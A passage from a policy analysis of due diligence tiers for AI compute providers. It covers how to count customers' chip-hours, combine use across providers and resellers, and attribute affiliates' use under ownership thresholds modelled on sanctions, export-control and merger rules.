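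The reports may not add much checking. 日本時事新聞 gives the bureau's estimate that the rule will add a net total of about 970 reports and 440 hours of work a year, an average of 27 minutes per report. That is enough time to fill in a form but too little to examine a data center, though the figures cover every kind of report under the rule, not only those on recommendation systems.

A stronger check would start by keeping exempt work on separate machines. An inspector could then examine the software on them and confirm that they send out only short lists of products or videos. The operator could also compare the number of chips with the number of people using the shop or app. Heavy use at night would be worth asking about, although the company might be retraining its recommendation system on the day's purchases. Operators have little time to set this up for existing customers. As Morrison Foerster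 note, the exemption interacts with the 90-day deadline for data centers that already serve covered companies, so an operator that wrongly relies on the exemption could be without a licence in February 2027.

### One total, two counters or a presumption

A due diligence tier could count workloads in several ways. The simplest is to keep one total for all use of AI chips. Another is to keep two totals, one for training and everything that contributes to it and one for the rest, each with its own threshold. A third is to presume that all use counts unless the customer shows that some of it should not.

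The table applies them to four invented customers. The single total and the presumption both use a threshold of 6.9 million chip-hours over twelve months. The two counters use 6.9 million for training and 20 million for everything else. The presumption allows exemptions only for non-AI work.

| Customer and use in chip-hours | One total | Two counters | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: 5 million training, 4 million inference | In | Out | In |
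| AI service: 9 million inference | In | Out | In |
| Weather institute: 8 million simulation | In | Out | Out, with evidence |
| Developer that labels 8 million of training as inference | In | Out unless caught | In |

Two counters give a regulator the most information and spare the AI service extra checks. But a customer can use almost 27 million chip-hours without reaching either threshold. The counters also depend entirely on the labels, and a customer that mislabels its training gets nearly three times the allowance. This design better suits laws that place safety duties on developers, where the difference between making a model and running one justifies the cost of an audit.

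For a tier that only requires identity checks, the presumption is the better choice. It puts the burden of proof on the customer, who knows what the chips did, and a customer that offers no proof only has to go through the checks. As proof, the weather institute could show readings from the 64-bit circuits or its published forecasts. Heim and colleagues also expect that, with more research, "confidential computing" could let customers prove facts about a workload without revealing its data or code.

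Exempting inference in the same way would bring back the labelling problem, because the customer would have to prove that it had not trained a model on the output and never would. Chip measurements can't show that, so the AI service in the table has to stay in the tier. Identity checks are a small cost for a company that spends about $18 million a year on chips, at the earlier price of $2 an hour.

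The provider should not make the final decision on exemptions, because it earns money from the customers it would be judging. A regulator could require the provider to keep the evidence for each exemption and could inspect a sample each year, starting with the customers whose exempt use is growing fastest.

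## Adding up one customer's use across several providers

A provider can measure a customer's use over any period, but only on its own machines. Under the earlier threshold of 6.9 million chip-hours (10^25 FLOP) over twelve months, a customer that rents 4 million from one provider and 4 million from another belongs in the tier, but each provider counts only 4 million, well under the threshold. In the example of company P and its affiliates, even if provider X knew to combine the use of its two customers, P and J, it would see only 8 of the group's 16 units.

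### Several providers as ordinary business

A customer that spreads its use like this is usually not hiding anything. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* gives an ordinary commercial reason for using a mix, which is that different chips and providers suit different work. According to OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, the company went from one compute provider to many within three years, and its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. In July 2025, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI adds Google Cloud as supplier to meet AI compute demands* (2025) listed Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. Later that year OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon, and Amazon has since said the contract will grow by $100 billion over eight years. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a purchase from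 the chip company Cerebras in January 2026. The latest addition, reported in November in Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026), provides 457 megawatts, more than twice OpenAI's entire capacity in 2023.

Anthropic disclosed many of its contracts in autumn 2026, while preparing to go public. In the table, Anthropic's minimum payments to the three big clouds come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), the SpaceX figure from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and the Akamai figure from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The figures for OpenAI's four largest contracts are estimates by the research firm Bernstein, reported in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

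| Customer | Provider | Size and period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About $250 billion |
| OpenAI | Amazon | About $138 billion |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion |
| OpenAI | Cerebras | $10 billion |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | 457 megawatts over six years |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 |
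| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Anthropic | Akamai | About $11.6 billion over seven years |

Neither company could stay out of the top tier by splitting its use among providers. Anthropic's minimum with Microsoft averages $6.7 billion a year, about 480 times the $14 million that 10^25 FLOP costs at the price given earlier. Every provider in the table would put its customer in the top tier using only its own records. Adding up use across providers matters for customers that use perhaps one to three times the threshold, and there is little public information about how many providers those customers have.

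Large developers show how easily a customer can move work between providers. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to choose which workloads run on which chips at which cloud. A smaller customer with similar software could automatically keep its use at every provider just under a threshold.

### Asking the customer

The simplest method is to have the customer declare how much compute it uses elsewhere when it signs up, and update the figure whenever it changes. The provider adds this figure to its own records and knows the total the same day.

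An honest declaration can go out of date quickly. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in a single quarter. Its two agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, can end on 90 days' notice. A yearly declaration would miss changes of this size, so a customer near the threshold should update its figure at least monthly.

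A dishonest declaration is hard to detect because public records don't show a customer's total compute use. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's share prospectus with the 2026 filings of the companies that supply it, invest in it or host its capacity. Both companies named each other in only four of 18 relationships. Akamai's filings, for example, named Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus did not mention Akamai. These gaps don't suggest that anyone broke the rules, since securities law doesn't require a company to name every supplier. But a provider has no chance of reconstructing a private start-up's compute contracts from public records if outsiders can't do it for a company as closely watched as Anthropic.

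### Reports to a government hub

With a hub, each provider reports the chip-hours of its larger customers to a government office, so the count depends less on the customer's honesty. The office adds up each customer's chip-hours and alerts all of that customer's providers when the total nears the threshold. It tells them only that the customer is close to the threshold or over it. One provider can then do the checks and share the result, so the customer doesn't have to prove its identity to each one.

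The hub is useful only if providers report often enough. Suppose the customer in the earlier 60-day example, which reached half the threshold on day 25 and all of it on day 50, splits its run evenly between two providers. If monthly reports fell on days 24 and 54, the hub would notice the customer only after it had crossed the threshold. Weekly reports would show the halfway mark by day 32 at the latest, leaving at least 18 days for the checks. The twice-yearly reports that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes would suit a regulator that wants statistics, but they are too slow for due diligence tiers because they could arrive months after the run had ended.

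Providers would need to report only customers whose use reaches a floor. If the floor were a tenth of the threshold, or 690,000 chip-hours a year, a customer would need more than ten providers to reach the threshold without appearing in any report. The floor would still create some error, because a customer just under it at three providers would have almost 30 percent of the threshold missing from its total. A lower floor would reduce this error but require more reports.

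Matching customer records across providers is a more serious weakness. One provider may know a customer by its trading name, another by its holding company's name and a third by an employee's email address. The hub would then record one large customer as three small ones.

### One number for every provider

US stock-market regulators had a similar problem, since each broker sees only the trades it handles. In response, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 13h-1 in 2011, which requires traders to add up their own trades. A "large trader" is a person or firm whose trades in US-listed shares reach 2 million shares or $20 million in one day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month. Traders must count purchases and sales at all their brokers, including those made by any company they control, and can't split their accounts to stay below the thresholds.

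A trader that reaches either level registers once with the SEC, which issues it a number. The trader gives this number to each of its brokers and tells them which accounts it applies to. The brokers attach the number to their records and give the records to the SEC on request, by the next morning if necessary. Traders can also register before they reach either level, so that they don't have to keep count.

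For compute, a number like this would solve the hub's matching problem. The world already has a suitable one in the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that companies use when they report derivatives trades. (Whether a subsidiary should share its parent's number is a matter for the attribution rule.)

The SEC's rule has a gap that a compute rule should not copy. Brokers have to look out for large traders who haven't registered, but they can meet this duty by checking only the accounts they hold for customers. A trader that spreads its business evenly over several brokers and never registers may give none of them a reason to ask. In September 2024 the SEC penalised two investment firms for failing to register. Under a compute rule, providers could require a registration number from every customer above the reporting floor, long before the customer reached the tier, so that registration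 would not depend on customers adding up their own use.

Someone also has to add up the activity recorded under the number. The SEC mostly uses the number to reconstruct trading after something has gone wrong, whereas a compute tier needs a current total.

### A live exchange and the cold-medicine limits

Some US pharmacies do get a current total of a buyer's purchases across pharmacies for pseudoephedrine, a common decongestant that is also used to make methamphetamine. A 2006 federal law limits each buyer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days at shops. It requires sellers to check identification and keep a logbook, but a paper logbook in one pharmacy doesn't record purchases at others.

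Many states therefore use an electronic system called the National Precursor Log Exchange, which the medicine's manufacturers pay for. The pharmacist enters the buyer's identification, and the system adds up the buyer's recent purchases at all participating shops, including those in other states. Within seconds, the pharmacist can see whether the sale would break a limit. If it would, state law usually requires the pharmacist to refuse.

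The exchange enforces the limits well but is much less effective at stopping methamphetamine production. The Government Accountability Office found in 2013 that electronic tracking had blocked excess purchases and helped police investigations, but had not reduced the number of illegal laboratories. Producers got around it by recruiting other people to buy for them, a practice called smurfing. Each recruit stayed within the limits and used genuine identification, so the system did not block their purchases. Oregon and Mississippi required a prescription instead, and the number of laboratories fell in both states, though other causes may have contributed.

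Smurfing, or splitting purchases among several buyers to stay under a limit, would take fewer recruits in computing than it does in the drug trade. A methamphetamine producer who wants 90 grams of pseudoephedrine in a month needs ten buyers at 9 grams each. A developer could get almost twice the compute threshold with only one extra company. But a new company that suddenly spends $10 million on chips is much easier to notice than a person buying a box of tablets. There is a strong argument for light identity checks on every customer, because an exchange can add up a customer's use across providers only if it recognises that the accounts belong to the same customer.

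Weekly reports to a hub would give most of the benefit of a live exchange, because a provider can cut off a customer on any day of a run that lasts weeks. A pharmacist needs an answer within seconds because they can't get the medicine back once they hand it over. Weekly reports could come too late for a very large cluster rented for a few days, but a capacity threshold at the provider would catch that anyway.

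### Adding without revealing the figures

Providers can also calculate a total without showing anyone their own sales. Suppose three providers have sold the same customer 4, 3 and 2 million chip-hours. Each provider picks two numbers at random, then chooses a third so that the sum of all three ends in the same two digits as its own figure in millions (04, 03 or 02). It keeps one of the three numbers and sends one to each of the other providers.

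| Provider | True figure | Number for X | Number for Y | Number for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 57 | 21 | 26 |
| Y | 3 | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Z | 2 | 15 | 68 | 19 |
| Last two digits of the column's sum | | 12 | 22 | 75 |

X receives 40 and 15, from which it can learn nothing about the sales of Y and Z. But the three column results add up to 109, and the last two digits, 09, give the correct total of 9 million. Real systems use the same method with much larger numbers.

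Publishing the total would still reveal too much. If only two providers served the customer, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. The providers can avoid this by keeping the column results secret and running a second calculation on them, called a secure comparison, that reveals only whether the total exceeds 6.9 million. The technique is practical, as Danish sugar-beet farmers used a related one in 2008 to set a market price without revealing their bids.

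Egan and Heim suggest a different tool, private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. This helps match customers, but someone still has to add up each customer's use. It also works only if both companies record the customer under the same name or number.

Cryptography can't stop a provider from entering a false figure. A provider that could repeat the comparison without limit could also find a rival's exact sales in about 23 attempts, by entering higher or lower false figures and watching the answer change. The rule would have to limit providers to, say, one calculation a week and let an auditor compare their entries with their bills.

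Within one country, a hub is simpler. A regulator that enforces a due diligence tier needs to inspect providers' records anyway, so hiding the totals from it gains little.

### Resellers and double counting

Providers also rent from each other. Sean notes that Microsoft, one of Anthropic's providers, rents some of its chips from other companies. Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025) reports, based on unnamed sources, that CoreWeave was to provide capacity to Google, which would sell it on to OpenAI. OpenAI was also renting directly from CoreWeave, under contracts then worth up to $15.9 billion.

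Suppose CoreWeave sells Google a million chip-hours and Google resells all of them to OpenAI. The count depends on who reports what.

| Reporting rule | OpenAI's count | Google's count |
|---|---|---|
| Each seller reports its direct buyer | 1 million | 1 million |
| Each seller reports the final user | 2 million | 0 |
| Each seller leaves the report to the other | 0 | 0 |
| Only the seller to the final user reports | 1 million | 0 |

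The last rule gives the right answer, but it relies entirely on the reseller. A better version keeps both reports and has the hub subtract resales:

Own use = chip-hours rented + chip-hours on own chips − chip-hours resold

Google rented a million chip-hours and resold them all to OpenAI. Its own use from this deal is therefore zero, and OpenAI's is a million. Google can't invent a resale to shrink its count, because it has to name a buyer, whose count then rises by the same amount. If a reseller won't name its buyers, the hub should leave the chip-hours in the reseller's count. A large reseller would then soon reach the top tier, where its provider would have to ask who the buyers are. Egan and Heim likewise want providers to look into customers that sublet compute.

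The final user should be the company that decides what software runs on the chips. An AI company that answers questions for millions of subscribers is therefore the final user, rather than the subscribers themselves. A broker that only introduces a buyer to a provider for a fee never controls any chips, so it has no use to count. But it may know the buyer better than the provider does, so the provider should get the buyer's details from it before the contract starts.

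Secret subletting remains a problem because the provider counts the chip-hours under the company that signed the contract. The total is right, but the provider checks the wrong company. Egan and Heim suggest that the government could search the dark web for this kind of resale.

### Data centers that companies own

A company's use of its own chips doesn't appear in any provider's billing records. Suppose a company owns 700 chips, which provide 6.1 million chip-hours a year, and rents another 1 million chip-hours from one provider. Its total is 7.1 million, just over the threshold, but the provider can see only the 1 million it rents out.

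Egan and Heim allow for their scheme to cover in-house computing, though they expect this would need new legal authority. The easiest way to include it is to treat the owner as a provider whose only customer is itself, and have it report to the hub like any other provider. Since there are no bills, the hub could assume that every chip runs all year unless the owner's logs show otherwise. It could check the number of chips against the chipmaker's sales records and the site's electricity use. These checks work well for a cluster of thousands of chips, but less well for chips a company bought second-hand.

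Some private data centers do have an outside company that can keep records. Forlini describes Anthropic Direct, a programme under which partners will find the sites and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment for $125.2 billion over five years. Those partners could report the number of chips even if they never see a bill for chip-hours. A rule should specify which company has to report, because otherwise each may reasonably think another is responsible.

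### Trade secrets, competition law and foreign providers

AI developers have a good reason to keep their compute figures from providers. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply it, invest in it and compete with it, may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs. A declaration that told each of them how much Anthropic rents from the other two would give them more insight. Under a hub, a provider would learn only its customer's tier, which is already obvious for a company of Anthropic's size. The hub's own database would still be valuable to a thief or a foreign government. Keeping only weekly totals and deleting them after twelve months would limit the damage from a breach.

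Competition law is a bigger obstacle to an exchange run by the providers. Rivals who know how much each sells to every customer can more easily divide the market between them. Egan and Heim take some hope from a statement by US competition authorities that companies may share information on cybersecurity threats. The comparison is weak because a description of a computer virus reveals nothing about sales. The authorities have also become stricter. In 2023 they withdrew older guidance that had protected some exchanges of data through a third party. Egan and Heim also suggest protection in a statute, which is safer. A law requiring each provider to report to the government also largely avoids the problem, since the providers then make no agreement with each other.

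No such law reaches every provider abroad. A customer could rent 4 million chip-hours in the United States and another 4 million in a country without a reporting rule. Egan and Heim hope most countries would join a common scheme, partly because the United States could withhold chips from those that don't. Until then, a rule can require customers to declare their worldwide use to the hub and penalize false declarations. That would work for companies with assets or business in the United States, but poorly for others.

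Countries that do have hubs may not want to share their companies' figures with each other. This is the best use for private summation, which could let two governments learn whether a customer's combined use exceeds the threshold without either revealing its own total. They would still need to agree on a common customer number and on what counts as a chip-hour.

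## Ownership thresholds for combining affiliated companies

Even a hub with perfect records would count each company's rentals separately, so a business with twenty subsidiaries could split its rentals among them and keep each one under the threshold. The simplest attribution rule combines companies according to who owns their shares. The best-known US rules of this kind come from sanctions and export controls.

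### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps a list of people and companies whose property is "blocked". Americans must freeze any of this property they hold and generally can't do business with its owners. A blocked person could get around this by trading through an unlisted subsidiary. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company is therefore also blocked if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it, alone or together, directly or indirectly.

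"Indirectly" has a narrow meaning here. In its published answers to common questions, OFAC explains that it refers to shares owned through a company that blocked persons themselves own by 50 percent or more. The rule works as a procedure:

1. Mark every person and company on the list as blocked.
2. For each remaining company, add up the shares that marked owners hold in it.
3. If they come to 50 percent or more, mark that company too.
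4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new company qualifies.

Suppose two people, Ames and Burke, are on the list. Ames owns 30 percent of company K and Burke owns 20 percent. K owns half of L, and L owns half of M. Ames also owns 45 percent of company R, which owns all of S. The other shareholders are not blocked.

| Company | Shares that blocked owners hold | Blocked | Ames and Burke's share if multiplied down the chain |
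|---|---|---|---|
| K | 30% + 20% | Yes | 50% |
| L | 50%, through K | Yes | 25% |
| M | 50%, through L | Yes | 12.5% |
| R | 45% | No | 45% |
| S | None, because R is not blocked | No | 45% |

The restriction passes from K down to M, but it stops at R, so R's full ownership of S has no effect. Multiplying the percentages gives almost the opposite ranking. Ames and Burke have a claim to only an eighth of the profits of M, which is blocked, while Ames has a claim to 45 percent of the profits of S, which is free to trade. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains in *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* that if blocked persons own less than 50 percent of a company, OFAC leaves that company out of later calculations and doesn't credit part of its holdings to them.

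Multiplying ownership percentages shows who benefits from a company's profits. OFAC's method comes closer to showing who can direct the company, because a person who controls K decides how K votes all of its shares in L. A parent that owns 60 percent of a company that owns 60 percent of another can usually direct both, although its multiplied share of the lower one is only 36 percent. OFAC's method is the better model for counting compute, because the count should depend on who can decide what the chips do.

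According to the law firm White & Case, OFAC set out a 50 percent presumption in February 2008 but, until August 2014, informally advised companies that it did not add together the smaller stakes of separate blocked owners. Under that advice, two blocked partners could each own 49 percent of a company without causing it to be blocked.

### The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule

The Commerce Department's main list, the Entity List, names foreign companies and other organisations that exporters can't supply with some or all controlled US products without a licence. For years a listing covered a company and its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned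 by listed companies. The bureau copied the Treasury's percentage because exporters already had to screen for it.

In the bureau's worked example, one listed company owns 35 percent of an unlisted firm and another listed company owns 15 percent. The larger owner is under strict controls. Exporters need a licence to send it anything the regulations cover, and the bureau presumes it will refuse. The smaller owner's restrictions cover fewer products, and the bureau reviews applications case by case. The stakes add up to 50 percent, so the strict controls apply to the unlisted firm, as they would if the two owners' stakes were swapped. They also apply to any company that the unlisted firm half owns. If the smaller stake were 14 percent, the total would be 49 percent, and the restrictions would not apply to the firm or to a subsidiary it wholly owned.

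The rule also adds up stakes held by owners on different lists. If an owner on the Entity List holds 30 percent of a company and an owner on the separate Military End-User List holds 20 percent, the company is restricted. Stakes held by people and companies under certain Treasury sanctions count in the same way.

The Affiliates Rule extends restrictions only from owners to the companies they own. A listed subsidiary doesn't bring its parent under the rule, or its sister companies (other subsidiaries of the same parent). A company that a listed firm controls but owns less than half of is also outside the rule, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, although exporters have to treat the connection as a warning sign and look into it. Mondaq's *BIS Expands Impact of US Export Controls With 50 Percent Rule* adds that the rule doesn't cover US companies with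 listed owners.

The Affiliates Rule is not currently in force. The bureau published it on 30 September 2025 and suspended it from 10 November. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the US and China. The bureau does not appear to have announced any further change by early December 2026.

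Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) notes that the old standard applies again in the meantime, so a listing covers a company's branches but not its separate subsidiaries. According to the compliance-data company Kharon, the bureau still encourages exporters to take extra care when supplying a listed company's subsidiary, sister company or parent. The Treasury's rule has stayed in force throughout.

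### Restricting affiliates and adding up their use

Both rules start from a name on a list, but a rule for counting compute can't, because most heavy users of compute aren't listed. Even some companies that might be expected to be listed are not. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US government panel approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. While DeepSeek stays off the list, its subsidiaries would not be restricted because DeepSeek owns them, even if the Affiliates Rule were active.

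A counting rule also has to cover a customer's parent companies and other companies under the same control. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, and in 2025 he controlled both. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before DeepSeek existed. Liang could move work between the two companies even if neither owned the other, so a count limited to DeepSeek and its subsidiaries would miss High-Flyer's chips.

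The sanctions method of adding up unrelated owners' stakes does not suit compute counting either. It makes sense for sanctions because the government wants to restrict all the owners. But suppose P, the parent company in the running example, owns 35 percent of a firm and an unrelated company owns 15 percent. Together they own half, but neither can direct the firm alone and they may never have been in contact. A counting rule should add stakes only within one customer group. If P owns 35 percent and its wholly owned subsidiary A owns the other 15, P does hold half, so the firm's compute use should count toward P's total.

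### How a joint venture can merge two strangers

If the 50 percent rule is adapted to count any two companies with an ownership link of 50 percent or more as one customer, it works for subsidiaries but fails for joint ventures.

In the running example, P and A used 4 and 3 units over twelve months, and J, which P half owned, used 4. A test based on shares leaves out V, which P controls by contract. Suppose an unrelated company, Q, owned the other half of J and used 5 units. P and Q would each have a 50 percent link to J, so the rule would merge all four companies into one customer with 16 units. Q would enter a tier that starts at 10, although Q and J together used only 9. If Q also owned half of a venture with a third firm, that firm and its subsidiaries would join the group as well.

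A rule that followed ownership links of 50 percent or more in every direction would have treated OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the chip designer Arm as a single customer. In 2025 OpenAI and SoftBank set up SB OAI Japan to sell AI services to businesses, and each owned half of it. SoftBank also owned about 90 percent of Arm.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the US government before large mergers. Whether they must notify can depend on the size of each side, so the rules add up the sales and assets of whole groups. This makes the merger rules a closer precedent for counting compute than sanctions rules are.

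Under these merger-filing rules, a firm controls a corporation if it holds 50 percent or more of the voting shares or has a contractual right to appoint half or more of the directors. It controls a partnership or similar business if it has a right to half or more of the profits, or of the assets if the business closes. An ultimate parent is an entity that no other entity controls, and it can be a person, such as a founder. Each ultimate parent forms a group with everything it controls. When two firms each hold half of a venture, the venture belongs to both groups, but the firms stay separate.

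For a compute customer, the procedure would trace control upward from the customer to each ultimate parent, meaning an entity that nobody else controls. It would then group each ultimate parent with every company that parent controls. If one of those companies is a joint venture, the procedure would not trace upward again to the venture's other owner. The customer would enter the tier if any group containing it reached the compute threshold.

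P's group is then P, A and J, with 11 units, and Q's group is Q and J, with 9. P, A and J are in the tier, and Q is not. J's 4 units count toward both totals, which is fine when the totals only determine who gets checked. A regulator that wanted to know how much compute a country uses would have to count them only once.

### How much of a venture's use to count

The calculation above attributes all of J's use to each owner. A rule could instead use pro rata attribution, which counts a share of J's use equal to each owner's stake, or attribute nothing and treat J as a separate customer.

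| Attribution of J's 4 units | P's group | Q's group |
|---|---|---|
| All to each owner | 11 | 9 |
| Pro rata | 9 | 7 |
| None | 7 | 5 |

P's group reaches the threshold of 10 only with full attribution. Pro rata attribution has a strong appeal because the groups' totals add up to the total compute used. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for corporate emissions, lets companies report a joint venture's emissions this way. Pro rata attribution would also suit a tax or a national limit on compute, where counting the same chips twice would mean taxing, or counting toward the limit, compute that nobody used.

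Identity checks have a different aim. If J trains a model, P may be able to use the whole model, and half a model would be useless to it. Pro rata attribution also rewards splitting compute across ventures. Suppose P half owns two ventures that each use 9.9 units. Together they use 19.8 units, but only 9.9 count towards P's total, so P could have access to almost twice the threshold without entering the tier. With no attribution, P could set up ten such ventures and none of their use would count towards its total.

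Full attribution can be too strict on an owner that uses little compute outside the venture. Suppose a hospital and an AI developer each own half of a venture that uses 12 units. The hospital rents a few chips for its own research, about 0.01 units a year, but the rule would put it in the tier because of the venture's use. A reasonable exception would be to check the venture and identify the hospital as an owner, but not apply the tier's checks to the hospital's own accounts while its use outside the venture stays below, say, a tenth of the threshold.

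Full attribution also needs less information. The provider only has to know whether each stake is above the threshold, whereas pro rata attribution requires the exact size of every stake in the ownership chain. For a start-up, those figures change each time it raises money.

### Thresholds of 10, 25 and 50 percent

Existing rules set different ownership thresholds depending on their purpose. US statistics on foreign direct investment include stakes of 10 percent or more, since a stake that large may give the investor some influence. Rules on beneficial owners commonly use 25 percent, including the US requirements for banks, the 2024 Commerce proposal for cloud companies and an EU regulation that applies from July 2027. The EU regulation multiplies percentages down the ownership chain, which suits the purpose of identifying the people who benefit from a company. Accounting standards generally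 require a parent to combine its accounts with those of a company in which it holds more than half of the votes.

| Threshold | Most direct owners that can qualify | A 50/50 venture counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent or more | 10 | Both owners |
| 25 percent or more | 4 | Both owners |
| 50 percent or more | 2 | Both owners |
| More than 50 percent | 1 | Neither owner |

A low threshold would combine companies that compete with each other. Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals, held about 14 percent of it in early 2025, so a 10 percent threshold would have counted Anthropic's use towards Google's total. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, held about 26 percent. A 25 percent threshold would have counted all of OpenAI's use towards each of them, and a 50 percent threshold would have counted it towards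 neither, even though the foundation appoints OpenAI's board. This is one reason a percentage cannot be the only test.

The effect on small companies is worse. Suppose an investment fund owns 25 percent of each of five start-ups, and each start-up uses 3 units a year. With a 25 percent ownership threshold, the fund's group reaches 15 units, and all five start-ups enter the tier. But none of them can use another's chips, and the fund probably can't order any of them to train a model.

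A 25 percent threshold can still be right for a beneficial-ownership check. A provider can ask a customer in the tier to name everyone who holds 25 percent or more, and still combine companies' compute use only when ownership reaches 50 percent. Asking for names takes little effort and tells the provider whom it is dealing with. Combining two companies' use can move both into a different tier, so it needs a closer link between them.

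Of the last two thresholds in the table, "50 percent or more" is better than "more than 50 percent", which leaves every equal joint venture outside both owners' groups. As the two-venture example showed, companies could easily exploit that. The stricter wording does ensure that each company has only one direct parent, so no use is counted in two totals. But allowing two parents does little harm in a counting rule, provided the rule doesn't merge the two parents into one group.

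### Ultimate parents and headquarters

The headquarters test in the November 2026 rule on remote access can give a very different answer from a search for majority owners.

The Chinese technology company Alibaba is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and headquartered in Hangzhou. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and no single owner holds half of them. Checking for a Chinese majority owner or a Chinese registered address would therefore miss it. The headquarters test identifies both Alibaba and its subsidiary in, for example, Singapore as Chinese.

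Conversely, a headquarters test can miss a company that is mostly Chinese-owned but run from elsewhere. Suppose Chinese investors own 80 percent of a company in equal stakes of 10 percent, and its managers work in Singapore. The company is its own ultimate parent and has its headquarters in Singapore, so the test doesn't cover it. Companies can also move their headquarters, as the AI start-up Manus did in 2025, from China to Singapore. A rule that relies on headquarters should define the term by where senior managers make decisions, because a registered address costs little to change.

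The same test can also exempt companies from a restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries where it considers smugglers likely to divert them. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. A US cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia can therefore get chips without the licence that a Malaysian-owned company would need.

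A joint venture can have two ultimate parents under the merger-filing definition. If a US firm and a Chinese firm each owned half of a data-center company in Malaysia, the US parent would qualify it for the exemption, while the Chinese parent would bring it under the restrictions on Chinese companies. It is sensible to apply the strictest owner's treatment, as the Affiliates Rule does, because otherwise a Chinese company could obtain the exemption by finding an American partner.

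Headquarters location is no guide to which companies' compute use should be added together. Thousands of unrelated companies are headquartered in Shanghai, and a single corporate group can include companies headquartered in a dozen countries.

### Stakes of 49 percent and missing records

The main argument for a fixed percentage is that people can apply it without judgement. A customer can tell from its share register whether anyone holds half of it, and two providers using the same register will reach the same answer. At 50 percent, a customer has at most two direct owners to report, compared with as many as ten at 10 percent. Commercial databases already screen companies at 50 percent because of the Treasury's rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expected those databases to make its own rule cheaper to follow.

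When the bureau suspended the Affiliates Rule, it expected to receive only 245 fewer licence applications over the year, but that figure covers just the paperwork that reaches the government. Under the rule, exporters also have to investigate the ownership of many foreign customers to find the few that need a licence, because checking a list of names is no longer enough. Compute providers would face the same kind of search, though a tier could limit it to customers whose use passes a reporting floor.

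The search is only as good as the records. The Bureau of Industry and Security itself warns of opaque ownership and poor data in some countries, and privately held companies often publish nothing. The United States has recently made its own records thinner. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to give the Treasury a register of the beneficial owners of some 32 million companies, but Orrick's *FinCEN Permanently Lifts Certain Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that the Treasury has now permanently exempted US companies and US persons. A provider that wants to know who owns a new company in Delaware will usually have to ask the company. (What the provider should do if it gets no clear answer is a separate choice, and the Affiliates Rule would have made exporters settle the question or apply for a licence.)

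Owners can also restructure to stay just below a fixed threshold, and there is good evidence that they restructure when the stakes are high enough. The Treasury sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and the energy and metals group En+ in April 2018. Within a year, Deripaska had cut his stake in En+ from about 70 percent to just under 45, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions on the company. This was an open negotiation, and the Treasury also insisted on limits to his voting rights and a more independent board, so it evidently didn't think the lower percentage was enough. In March 2022 another Russian businessman, Andrey Melnichenko, gave up his interest in a large fertiliser company and a coal company the day before the EU sanctioned him, and his wife took his place. The EU sanctioned her three months later.

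The bureau put the Chinese server maker Inspur on the export-control Entity List in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. Under the standard that applied then, and that applies again now, exporters could treat those subsidiaries as unlisted companies for two years. The bureau cited this pattern of adding affiliates one by one as a reason for the Affiliates Rule. These cases show that owners and groups use such gaps, but not how often. Nobody appears to have published a count of companies whose owners settled just below 50 percent to avoid a restriction.

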